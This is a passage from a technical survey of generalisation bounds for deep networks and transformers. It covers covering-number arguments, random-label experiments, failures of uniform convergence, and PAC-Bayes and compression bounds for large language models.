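Rounding costs little at small radii and sampling costs little at large ones, so it can pay to use both on the same matrix. Antoine Ledent, Rodrigo Alves and Yunwen Lei did this for fully connected and convolutional networks in 2025. A W × W matrix A stretches W perpendicular directions by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, its singular values. Choose a threshold τ and write A = A₁ + A₂, where A₁ contains the directions with σᵢ > τ and A₂ the rest. For some p between 0 and 2, let

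S = σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …

The p-th root of S is the Schatten norm of A. For p = 2, S is the squared Frobenius norm, and for p = 0 it is the rank, the number of nonzero singular values. For p between 0 and 2, S acts as a softened rank.

At most S/τ^p singular values exceed τ, so A₁ has low rank and about 2W·S/τ^p free parameters, which we can round. In A₂ every singular value is at most τ, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most Wτ². Its (2,1)-norm is at most √W times its Frobenius norm, and sampling covers it at the price given above. For inputs of length at most 1, the two entropies, without logarithms, are

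2W · S/τ^p for the low-rank part, and W²τ²/ε² for the remainder

A higher threshold makes the first smaller and the second larger. When they balance, the total is of order

W^((2p+2)/(p+2)) · S^(2/(p+2)) · (1/ε)^(2p/(p+2))

The exponent of 1/ε is never above 1, whereas sampling alone gives 2. Dudley's integral therefore converges down to zero.

The table shows the results, without logarithmic factors, for a matrix of width 1,000 with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1000.

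| Cover | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Round all weights | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sample entries of the whole matrix | 164,000 | 16.4 million |
| Split, using the actual singular values | 27,000 | 272,000 |
| Split, using only S for p = 1 | 533,000 | 2.5 million |

At ε = 0.1, the best split rounds the seven largest directions and samples the rest. The last row is much larger because S alone doesn't determine the singular values, so the general formula allows for a remainder in which all 1,000 equal τ. At ε = 0.01, rounding the whole matrix, which corresponds to p = 0, gives a better bound than the formula for p = 1. This case is important for deep networks because they need very small radii in their early layers.

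### How attention passes on an error

A transformer reads a sequence of T tokens, such as words or parts of words, each represented by a vector of W coordinates. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, study a simplified version with L blocks. In each block, a query–key matrix assigns a score to every pair of tokens. For each token, the softmax function turns its T scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The attention output for that token is the average of all token vectors under these weights, multiplied by a value matrix. The block then applies an activation function and a feedforward matrix, and shrinks any vector longer than 1 to length 1. After the last block, a linear function of one designated token's vector gives the prediction.

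To pass a cover through a block, we measure the distance between two sequences by the largest difference at any token. Suppose every token vector changes by at most η, and let q and v be the spectral norms of the query–key and value matrices.

1. Each score changes by at most 2qη, because it depends on two tokens of length at most 1.
2. For any one token, the absolute changes in the softmax weights add up to at most twice the largest change in a score, or 4qη.
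3. The output is an average of vectors of length at most v, so it changes by at most v(1 + 4q)η.

The sequence length does not appear in the bound, because attention averages over tokens with weights that add up to 1. However, the bound can grow quickly with depth. If all spectral norms are 1 and the activation is ReLU, each block can multiply an error by C = 5. In a network of 12 blocks, the bound therefore allows an error made in the first block to grow by a factor of 5¹¹, or about 49 million.

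The sequence length can still enter through the covers of the individual matrices. A cover based on the sample has to be accurate at all nT tokens at once, which adds a factor of ln(nT) to the entropy. We can remove this factor with a stronger restriction, that the absolute values of all entries of A add up to at most a. This sum is known as the (1,1)-norm, and bounding it lets us sample entries without looking at the tokens. Some average of k such entries is within a/√k of A in the Frobenius norm, so the error is at most a/√k at every vector of length at most 1, however many tokens there are.

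### Three bounds for transformers

Benjamin Edelman, Surbhi Goel, Sham Kakade and Cyril Zhang proved a norm-based bound for multi-layer transformers in 2022. Jacob Trauger and Ambuj Tewari removed the dependence on sequence length in 2024 by limiting the (1,1)-norm. In May 2026, Sakai and Imaizumi instead split each matrix into a low-rank part and a remainder. All three also limit the spectral norms and give a generalisation gap of order (factor)/√n. The table compares the factors, leaving out logarithms and treating the spectral norms as constants.

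| Bound | Further limit on each matrix | Factor | Factor with spectral limits only | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | (2,1)-norm at most a | a · C^L · L^(3/2) | C^L · L^(3/2) · W | logarithmic |
| Trauger and Tewari | (1,1)-norm at most a | a · C^L · L^(3/2) | C^L · L^(3/2) · W^(3/2) | none |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | none; p chosen after training | S^(1/(p+2)) · C^(Lp/(p+2)) · L^((2p+2)/(p+2)) · W^((p+1)/(p+2)) | √L · W, with p = 0 fixed in advance | logarithmic |

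The two older bounds usually depend on the width through the norm a, even though they appear not to. A matrix of rank r and spectral norm 1 can have a (2,1)-norm as large as √(rW) and a (1,1)-norm as large as W√r, which is how the width enters the fourth column.

Smaller values of p lower the exponent of C. With p = 2, which amounts to limiting the Frobenius norms, the factor contains C^(L/2) instead of C^L. For C = 5 and 12 layers, that is about 16,000 instead of 244 million. However, the width factor is W^(3/4), which is larger than the √W of Edelman and colleagues under the same limit. With p = 0 and rank at most r, the factor is √(LrW), which does not contain C^L.

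It does not disappear completely, however. In a rank-based cover, the radius for an early layer is about ε/C^L, so the entropy contains the logarithm of C^L/ε. This logarithm grows in proportion to L, which turns the √L in the bound into L. Even without the logarithm, the square of √L · W is LW², a third of the 3LW² entries in the weight matrices. So when only the spectral norms are limited, the best of the three bounds is again a count of the weights.

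Choosing p after training requires a further union bound. Sakai and Imaizumi divide the interval from 0 to 2 into a grid for each of the 3L matrices and divide the possible values of S into ranges that double in size. They assign each combination a share of the failure probability. This adds only about L ln(L + ln W) to the usual confidence term ln(1/δ), but it can make the main term up to √L times larger than with a common p fixed in advance.

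We could also combine these covers with offset Rademacher complexity, as Li and colleagues do with theirs, under the conditions discussed earlier.

All three bounds in the table treat a whole sequence and its label as one example. The tokens within a sequence can depend on each other in any way, but the sequences must be independent of each other. The sample size n is the number of sequences, regardless of their length.

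### The comparison on BERT Miniatures

Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factor in their bound and the corresponding factor in the bound of Edelman and colleagues for 24 trained models from BERT Miniatures, a public collection of small versions of the language model BERT. The models have 2 to 12 layers and widths of 128, 256, 512 or 768. Both factors omit constants, logarithms and the sample size, so neither is an error bound. They also leave out parts of BERT that the theorems don't cover, including residual connections, biases and the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors.

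Each layer of BERT has one attention head for every 64 units of width, and each head has its own query–key and value matrices, of rank at most 64. The layer's two feedforward matrices have no such limit on their rank. Sakai and Imaizumi compare how fast their factor and the earlier one grow, dividing each by its value for the smallest model. Their factor grows more slowly with both depth and width. They also find that the (2,1)-norms and (1,1)-norms of the trained matrices increase with width, so treating these norms as constants is unrealistic.

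The best p turned out to be 0 for every matrix in all 24 models. Any larger p brings in a power of the propagation factor C^L, and the singular values don't fall fast enough to compensate. This makes the new factor easy to calculate, because for p = 0 a matrix of rank r contributes √(rW). If every matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, a model with L layers has a factor of about

L · (W^(3/2)/4 + 2W)

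Going from 2 to 12 layers multiplies this by 6, and going from width 128 to 768 multiplies it by about 11. From the smallest model to the largest, it grows from about 1,240 to 82,300, a factor of 66.

The formula depends on the trained weights only through their ranks, and random matrices of the same shapes almost always have the same ranks, so the factor would be the same before training. These matrices have 12LW² entries, and the square root of that number grows by a factor of only 15 between the smallest and the largest model, to about 9,200. The comparison shows that products of norms grow quickly in trained transformers, but by the same measure a simple count of the weights does better than either factor.

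### Predicting the next token

In the bounds so far, a transformer outputs a single number. A language model outputs a probability for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, and V is typically between 30,000 and 100,000. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, published in June 2026, cover this case by limiting the size of each weight instead of the norms of the matrices. Let the transformer have L blocks with H attention heads each, and feedforward networks with D hidden layers of width M. If all weights are between −B and B, with B ≥ 1 and M ≥ W, then

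ln N(H, ε) ≤ (2VW + 4HLW² + 3LDM²) · ln( 3 + (6H)^(10L²) · (B(M+1))^(38L²D) · B/ε )

where the H inside N(H, ε) is the hypothesis space, as before. The first bracket is roughly the number of weights. It grows linearly with the vocabulary, because each token has its own W weights at the input and another W at the output. The document length T does not appear, although the distance is the largest difference over all possible documents of that length.

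Suppose V = 50,000, W = 768, L = H = 12, D = 1, M = 3,072 and B = 1. The first bracket is about 756 million, and doubling the vocabulary would increase it by only 10%. But the logarithm is about 50,000, compared with 26 bits per parameter for the small ReLU network in the previous section. The blocks here contain no normalisation, so the vectors and attention scores can grow from block to block. The cover is small enough to give a convergence rate but far too large to give a numerical guarantee.

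To obtain the rate, Kong and colleagues need a model of text. The probability of the next token depends on a language function, which is the same for all documents, and a context function, which is drawn afresh for each document. Both depend on only a few preceding tokens, and both are smooth when similar tokens have nearby embeddings. For ERM with the loss −ln p, the excess risk is then at most of order

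V/n + (error in the language function) + (error in the context function) + (a term that shrinks as V grows)

up to logarithms, where n is the number of documents. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a million documents, V/n is 0.05. The error in the language function falls with n at the usual rate for smooth functions.

The error in the context function falls with the document length T instead. The transformer has to estimate this function from its input document, and Kong and colleagues show that attention can do so by averaging over earlier positions preceded by similar tokens. If the context function is Lipschitz and depends on one token, embedded on the sphere in three dimensions, this error is of order T^(−1/2), or 0.01 for a document of 10,000 tokens.

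The dependence between tokens therefore affects only the approximation error. Given the context function, the tokens within a document form a Markov chain, and the proof must show that averages over such a chain converge. In the covering argument, each document is one independent example, and the loss is measured only on its last token. In practice, training uses the loss at every position. Kong and colleagues leave open whether the language function could then be learned at a faster rate that also involves T.

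### A few long strings or many short ones

With a fixed number of training tokens, we can train on more documents or on longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (October 2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analyse this choice for models that must also work on strings longer than those in training. Their transformers store all numbers with a fixed precision and have no positional encoding. This makes the hypothesis space finite, so they can count its functions directly.

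They assume that some transformer in the class computes the target exactly and that training finds one with no errors on the sample. A transformer that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all strings gets n random strings right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). If each of P parameters can take F values, there are at most F^P transformers, and the union bound shows that

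n ≥ (1/ε) · [ P ln F + ln(1/δ) ]

strings are enough. For a million 16-bit parameters and ε = 0.1, this is about 111 million strings. The guarantee covers only strings of the lengths seen in training.

For longer strings, Henry and colleagues use the fact that such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. The same holds for an automaton that tracks whether two transformers have given different outputs. Let c be an upper bound on the number of state changes it can make. If two transformers agree on all strings of length up to c, they agree on all strings. Random strings of length c are rarely long enough in practice, because each letter may leave the state unchanged. With an alphabet of q equally likely letters, each letter causes a change with probability at least 1/q until no further change is possible. Let g(K) be the probability of at least c successes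 in K independent trials with success probability 1/q. For training strings of length up to K, the error on strings up to any greater length is then at most

(q/(q − 1)) · (P ln F + confidence term) / (n · g(K))

When q = 2 and c = 10, g(K) is zero for K below 10, so there is no guarantee for any number of strings. For K = 10 it is 1/1,024, and for K = 20 it is 0.59. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the required number of strings by a factor of about 600 and the number of tokens by a factor of about 300. Beyond K = 20, lengthening the strings can reduce the required number by at most a further factor of 1.7, so it becomes better to add strings.

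One of Henry and colleagues' test tasks, detecting whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared, shows why length matters so much. No string shorter than 15 letters contains a positive example, and in a random string it takes about 50 letters on average for all 15 to appear. They trained ordinary transformers on this and two other families of tasks, kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed, as the theory predicts.

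More complex targets required more and longer strings, while the size of the trained network had little effect. A bound that counts the network's parameters doesn't predict this. Henry and colleagues also analyse a learner that draws random parameters until it finds a network that fits the sample. Simple targets correspond to many parameter settings, so this learner tends to find them. The number of samples it needs depends mainly on the size of the smaller network that computes the target, and grows linearly rather than quadratically with the width of the trained network.

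The independence assumption is stronger here than in the other transformer bounds. The strings are independent, and the main theorem also assumes that the letters within each string are independent, because every letter must have a fixed chance of moving the automaton forward. The theorem extends to some other distributions, but it does not cover text with arbitrary dependence between tokens. The bounds on c are also very large. Henry and colleagues prove that any such bound must grow at least linearly with the number of layers and with the number of values F that the arithmetic can represent, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers. They conclude that their results predict how the requirements scale but do not yet give realistic numbers for particular models.

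## How well do these bounds describe trained networks?

Most of the bounds above are vacuous for trained networks of practical size. They allow an error rate above 100%, while the network's actual error on new data may be a few per cent. This could happen for three reasons. The hypothesis space may contain many functions that training never returns. The bound may be large because it has to hold for every distribution, including some far less favourable than real data. Or the estimate of the covering number may be loose, which is the only one of the three problems that a better cover can fix.

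### Loose covers

*Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, 2022) measures how far covering bounds are from being useful for sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. For each bound, it calculates how many examples would be needed to bring the training loss plus the bound below 1. A network with three hidden layers of 250 neurons has an error on new images only one or two percentage points above its training error, yet even the best bound needs about 10¹¹ examples, over a million times as many as MNIST contains. Bounds based on weight norms do worse than bounds that count weights.

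Part of the excess comes from covering a network layer by layer, because the cover has to allow for the steepest function that the later layers could compute. Composition can turn small covering numbers into infinite ones. The functions wx with w and x between 0 and 1 have a small cover, and the function 1/y needs one ball, but the compositions 1/(wx) have no finite cover. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani avoid this problem by adding Gaussian noise between layers. If two values differ by much less than the noise, their noisy versions have almost the same distribution, and no later layer can make these distributions easier to tell apart, however large its weights. The entropy depends only logarithmically on the noise level, so even a standard deviation of 10⁻²⁴⁰ gives a tighter bound than the others in their comparison. The figure of 10¹¹ already includes this improvement.

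### Networks that fit random labels

For common architectures, even the exact covering number would give a vacuous bound. The evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. They then trained the same networks with the same settings after replacing every label with a random one. The table shows the results without data augmentation or weight decay.

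| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Fitting random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

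This ability is almost exactly what Rademacher complexity measures, so with two categories the complexity of such a class would be close to 1. By Mendelson's lower bound, the largest gap in classification error is then about 25 percentage points or more on average. This also applies to the true labels, because the complexity doesn't depend on the labels. So at this sample size, no bound that holds for the whole class can guarantee a gap much below 25 points, however tight its cover.

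A simple construction shows why fitting arbitrary labels needs so few weights. It uses a direction a for which the n numbers a·xᵢ all differ, and sorts the inputs by these numbers. It places one threshold bⱼ just below each a·xⱼ and above a·xⱼ₋₁. The matrix with entries max(0, a·xᵢ − bⱼ) is triangular with a positive diagonal, so it is invertible, and some choice of output weights produces any n labels exactly. This takes d weights for a, n thresholds and n output weights. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the total 2n + d is about 103,000, far fewer than the networks in the table have.

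Regularisation does not always keep the class small. Zhang and colleagues found that Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels with weight decay turned on, although AlexNet did not. With the true labels, turning off both data augmentation and weight decay reduced Inception's test accuracy only from 89.1% to 85.8%.

Later work has accepted these decade-old results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes from them that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and that an informative bound must also use something like margins, norms, compression or the geometry of the data. The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that use these additional properties, since a network that fits random labels may have larger weights or smaller margins than one that fits true labels.

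### Norm-based bounds can grow with the sample

If training keeps the weights small, we can replace the full class with a ball of small norm. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether this ball stays small as the sample grows. They trained networks of depth five and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using one example per gradient step, until each network classified 99% of its training images correctly with a margin of at least 10.

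The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. As a result, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew like n^0.68, despite the √n in their denominators. With 16 times as many examples, the test error would fall by a factor of 3.3 while the bounds would rise by a factor of 6.6. Bounds that count parameters do fall, like 1/√n. The norm-based bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they do not always grow this way.

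The bounds are still too large in 2026. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) evaluates the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The bound lies between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶, while the measured generalisation gap is about two percentage points. The BERT comparison by Sakai and Imaizumi pointed to the same problem for transformers.

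### No measure is tight for every distribution

Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum, Jonathan Shafer and Thomas Weinberger showed in 2023 that if the class can fit arbitrary labels, no bound computed from the sample and the learned function, in whatever way, can be close to the true error for all learning methods and all distributions.

A coin-tossing example shows that a bound calculated only from the sample and the returned function can't always be close to the true error. Suppose 2n equally likely inputs are labelled by fair coin tosses. In the first case, the method returns the true labelling, so its error is zero. In the second, it returns a function that agrees with the true labels on the sample and follows new coin tosses elsewhere. A sample of size n misses about 61% of the inputs, and this function mislabels about half of those, so its error is about 30%. The sample and the returned function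 have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any bound calculated from them therefore has the same average value in both, so it must be off by at least 15 percentage points on average in one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues also prove a trade-off for bounds that may depend on the learning algorithm. If an algorithm learns certain families of distributions well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. This does not rule out a tight bound for natural images or text, but such a bound has to build in some assumption that favours them.

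In the classical theory, a class is learnable under every distribution only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still fail to explain how a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

### Uniform convergence over the returned functions only

Nagarajan and Kolter also construct an example that has none of the three faults. They fix the distribution, keep only functions that the algorithm returns, and consider the best possible uniform bound instead of an estimate from a cover, but the bound is still vacuous.

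The labels are ±1 with equal probability. Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z has D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32 and it has no connection with the label. The classifier is linear, f(x) = w₁·(signal) + w₂·z. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y f(x) on every example, which gives

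w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ

The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n/n = 4 to y f(x) for every input. The noise contribution depends on whether the input was in the training sample. On a new input, w₂·z has mean zero and standard deviation about 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. On a training input, w₂ contains the term yᵢzᵢ, which adds |zᵢ|², or about 32. We now reverse the sign of the noise in each training example, keeping the signal and the label.

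| Input | Signal | Noise | y f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1, wrong about 4 times in 100,000 |
| Training | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1, right |
| Training, noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1, wrong |

So the classifier f_S trained on a sample S has almost no error on new data, but it misclassifies every example in the reversed sample S′. Since the Gaussian distribution is symmetric, S′ is as likely to be drawn as S.

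A uniform bound may ignore a set of unlucky samples with total probability δ, say 1/4. We call the remaining samples good. S and S′ each have probability at most 1/4 of not being good, so with probability close to 1/2 or more, both are good and f_S behaves as in the table. Then f_S belongs to the class, because training returns it on a good sample, and the bound must hold on S′. The expected error of f_S is nearly 0 and its average error on S′ is 1, so the bound must be nearly 1. Discarding more functions or choosing a better norm can't lower the bound, because the class already contains only functions that training returns.

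The standard norm calculation fails in the same way. The weight vector has length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the Rademacher complexity bound is about 34 for every n. With a margin of 36, twice this bound divided by the margin is about 1.9.

A second example uses a trained network instead of an explicit formula. Two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units is trained to separate them using n examples, with n between 4,096 and 65,536. Its test error falls like 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter then move each training point to the other sphere and switch its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassifies every point in it.

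They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small irregularities near the training data. Their argument concerns training without explicit regularisation and bounds on the absolute value of the gap, so it doesn't rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

### Ways round the example

The failure comes from testing f_S on S′, a sample on which training would never have returned it. We can exclude such pairs by considering, for each sample, only the functions that fit it perfectly, which rules out f_S on S′. The remaining functions in the example all have small expected error, so their gaps are small too.

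Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro proposed this restriction in 2020, and with Frederic Koehler they proved sharp bounds of this kind for linear regression with Gaussian inputs in 2021. Suppose the inputs have a few signal coordinates and a very large number of weak noise coordinates, whose variances add up to λ. Under suitable conditions on these variances, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the sample exactly has an expected squared loss of at most about

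B²λ/n

To see how sharp the bound is, suppose the labels contain noise of variance σ². The n noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and have squared length about λ, so fitting the label noise exactly adds about nσ²/λ to the squared length of the weight vector. Substituting this for B² in the bound gives σ², the smallest loss any predictor can reach. The weights on the signal coordinates add only a term of order λ/n. Ordinary uniform convergence cannot give this result, because a function that fits noisy labels exactly has a gap of at least σ² between its training and test loss for every n.

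A different reply, by Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, is to apply uniform convergence to a surrogate Q that is close to the trained function but depends less on the sample. The gap of f̂ splits into three terms:

L(f̂) − Lₙ(f̂) = [L(f̂) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − Lₙ(Q)] + [Lₙ(Q) − Lₙ(f̂)]

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. In the linear example, we can take Q to be the classifier with w₂ = 0. This classifier makes no errors on the sample or on new data, so the last two terms are zero. The first term is the error that the noise causes on new inputs, which we calculated directly.

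Negrea and colleagues work out a case with inputs of 2d random bits, where the label records whether at most half of the bits are 1. Their learner answers correctly except when an input is not in the sample but its mirror image, with every bit flipped, is. It therefore errs on at most n of the 2^(2d) inputs, but ignoring ties, it misclassifies nearly the whole mirrored sample, so uniform convergence fails as before. For the surrogate, they redraw the first k bits of every training input at random and average the resulting classifiers. This leaves the expected error unchanged and reduces the error on the mirrored sample to about 2^(−k). The expected gap of the original learner is then at most

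(n − 1)/2^(2d) + 2 √(ln 2) · √( n[(2d − k)n + 1] ) / 2^k

With 100 bits and 1,000 examples, redrawing 20 bits gives a bound of about 1.4%.

It is hard to find a useful surrogate Q for a deep network. If Q keeps all the information in the sample, it equals f̂, so replacing f̂ with Q doesn't help. A Q that keeps none of it is the average of f̂ over all possible training samples, and the decomposition then only restates the original gap.

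The size of the class can still matter under either reply. In regression with a convex, bounded class and Gaussian noise, Kur and Rakhlin show that the error of ERM at the sample inputs is at least about 1/64 of the squared Gaussian complexity of the whole class, however simple the true function is. ERM can do better on new inputs, but only if the functions very close to the true one are together about as complex as the whole class. Predictors that fit noisy labels and still generalise can satisfy this condition, because they follow a simple function and add narrow spikes at the training points. The spikes can take any pattern on the sample but hardly change the function elsewhere.

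### Giving functions unequal weight

Instead of dividing the failure probability δ equally among M functions, we can divide it unequally, as we did for the limits on a network's weights. Choose a prior π, which assigns each function a weight before we see the data, with weights that add up to 1. If f may fail with probability π(f)δ, Hoeffding's inequality shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

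L(f) ≤ Lₙ(f) + √( [ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) )

for losses between 0 and 1. Equal weights give back the old bound with ln M. A compression bound gives a function whose code has b bits the weight 2^(−b), so b ln 2 takes the place of ln M. For a gap of at most 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.05, the code may have only about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, for a network with over a million weights.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the average loss of a random predictor that draws a function from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. The relative entropy of Q to the prior replaces ln(1/π(f)). If small random changes to the weights hardly affect the network, Q can be broad, which makes the relative entropy much smaller than the information needed to specify every weight precisely.

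*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the resulting guarantees for networks on MNIST as influential. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first in 2017. For a two-class version of MNIST and a network with 600 hidden units and random weights, their bound was about 16%, compared with a test error of about 3%. For random labels the bound exceeded 100%, as it should. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues extended such guarantees to ImageNet by compressing a network to a few hundred kilobytes. They guaranteed an error rate of at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. A test set of 10,000 held-out examples determines a fixed network's error to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Because a test set measures generalisation far more accurately than these bounds do, their main purpose is to explain it.

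Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2023. For a heavily compressed version of GPT-2, they guaranteed a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token on new documents, compared with 15.6 bits for guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to models as large as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 by counting tokens instead of documents as examples.

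A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 2 trillion tokens. At 4 bits per parameter, its code has 0.14 bits per training token, and the square root in the bound is about 0.22 for a loss between 0 and 1. The tokens are not independent, so a martingale inequality replaces Hoeffding's. It applies because the difference between the loss on each token and its conditional mean, given the preceding text, has mean zero. The resulting guarantee covers new continuations of the contexts in the training text, not entirely new documents. In 2025 Finzi and colleagues showed that the bound on the gap can still shrink when the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, because larger models have less variable losses and lose less accuracy when we round their weights.

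These bounds apply to the compressed or randomised network, and the prior has to favour the functions that training will find. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that explanations based on the simplicity of an individual trained model lack a theorem connecting that simplicity to generalisation. Choosing a prior provides such a theorem, but only relative to that prior. Any function has a short code under some prior, so the guarantee is stronger for functions the chosen prior favours, whether or not we would call them simple.

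### Counting only near the trained function

When H is infinite, a prior usually gives each individual function weight zero. Li and Xu therefore use the prior mass of a ball around the trained function. They call the logarithm ln(1/π(B(f, ε))) the pointwise dimension of f at scale ε, where B(f, ε) is the ball of radius ε around f. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f and every ε > 0 satisfy

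L(f) − Lₙ(f) ≤ (5/4) · ( ε + √( [ln(1/π(B(f, ε))) + ln(m/δ)] / (2n) ) )

where m is about log₂(4√n) + 1, or 11 for 50,000 examples. The distance between two functions can be any distance that is at least the difference between their generalisation gaps. To prove the bound, apply a PAC-Bayes bound to a function drawn from the prior restricted to the ball. Its relative entropy is exactly ln(1/π(B(f, ε))), and every function in the ball has a gap within ε of the gap of f.

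The ordinary cover is a special case. For the squared loss, 4M times the supremum norm is a suitable distance, as in Theorem B. Suppose N = N(H, ε) balls of radius ε in this distance cover H, and the prior gives each centre weight 1/N. Every f in H has a centre within ε, so the ball of radius ε around f has mass at least 1/N, and the pointwise dimension at f is at most ln N(H, ε). No prior can do much better for all functions at once. If a prior gives the ball of radius ε around every function in H mass at least 1/K, then any set of functions in H that are pairwise more than 2ε apart has at most K members, because the balls around them don't overlap. A largest such set is also a 2ε-cover of H, so N(H, 2ε) ≤ K. The smallest value that any prior can achieve for the largest pointwise dimension therefore lies between ln N(H, 2ε) and ln N(H, ε).

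The gain comes from letting the bound vary between functions. In the earlier ReLU network with 20,301 parameters, the cover of all networks had an entropy of about 670,000 bits, and the cover of those with at most 1,000 nonzero parameters had an entropy of 39,000 bits. A prior that divides its mass equally between the two covers gives every sparse network a pointwise dimension of at most about 39,001 bits and adds one bit to the bound for the others.

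For deep networks, Li and Xu bound the pointwise dimension using the features that each layer receives. If the features entering a 1,000 × 1,000 layer vary in only ten directions, changes to the weights in all other directions have no effect on the output, so only 10,000 numbers matter. The prior must be chosen without knowing the ten directions, so specifying them takes about 10,000 more, but the total is still far below the layer's million weights. Li and Xu add up these numbers over the layers, with logarithmic factors for the required precision, and call the result the Riemannian Dimension. The table shows their results for ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10. The fourth column is the leading term of the bound without its constants, found by dividing the dimension by n = 50,000 and taking the square root.

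| Network | Parameters | Riemannian Dimension | √(dimension/n) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 269,000 | 8.8 million | 13.3 | 7.5 points |
| ResNet-32 | 463,000 | 10.0 million | 14.1 | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-56 | 851,000 | 5.2 million | 10.2 | 6.4 points |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 2.6 million | 7.2 | 5.8 points |

From ResNet-32 onwards, the dimension falls as the network and its accuracy grow, even though the number of parameters rises. For ResNet-110 it is about 1,000 times smaller than the corresponding VC bound. But the leading term of the generalisation bound stays well above 1, so the bound is still vacuous. The dimension also exceeds the number of parameters in every row, although it includes logarithmic factors that the parameter count leaves out.

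Several choices in the calculation affect these figures. Li and Xu treat the ResNets as fully connected networks and use products of spectral norms in place of local Lipschitz constants. They also count feature directions at the radius that minimises the bound. In ResNet-110 most layers have an effective rank of zero because all their features are too small to count at this radius. A smaller dimension can therefore result from a larger radius as well as from simpler features.

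The bound also depends on unknown quantities, as Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows. Suppose the prior is the distribution of classifiers trained on an independent sample. Almost all of them agree with f_S on nearly every input, both in S and outside it, so a small ball around f_S has most of the mass and the bound is small. But to choose this prior and measure distances in this ball, we have to know the distribution of the data, which would already give us the test errors we wanted to bound.

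For networks, we don't know how the features vary over the whole distribution. A network could map its training inputs into a few directions and new inputs into many others, and the sample alone would not show this. Li and Xu prove a version of the bound that uses only the observed features, but it requires two conditions to hold simultaneously for every layer, every scale and all weights in a fixed ball. In the directions that count at the given resolution, the average squared size of the features over the distribution must be at most a constant times their average squared size on the sample. In every other direction, the average over the distribution must stay below a constant times the resolution. They leave open whether these conditions follow from simpler properties of the features, such as how rarely they take extreme values. Their experiments use the observed features, so the dimensions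 in the table can be used in a valid bound only if both conditions hold for these networks. They suggest sample splitting, which sets part of the data aside, as another possible way to handle the unknown variation.
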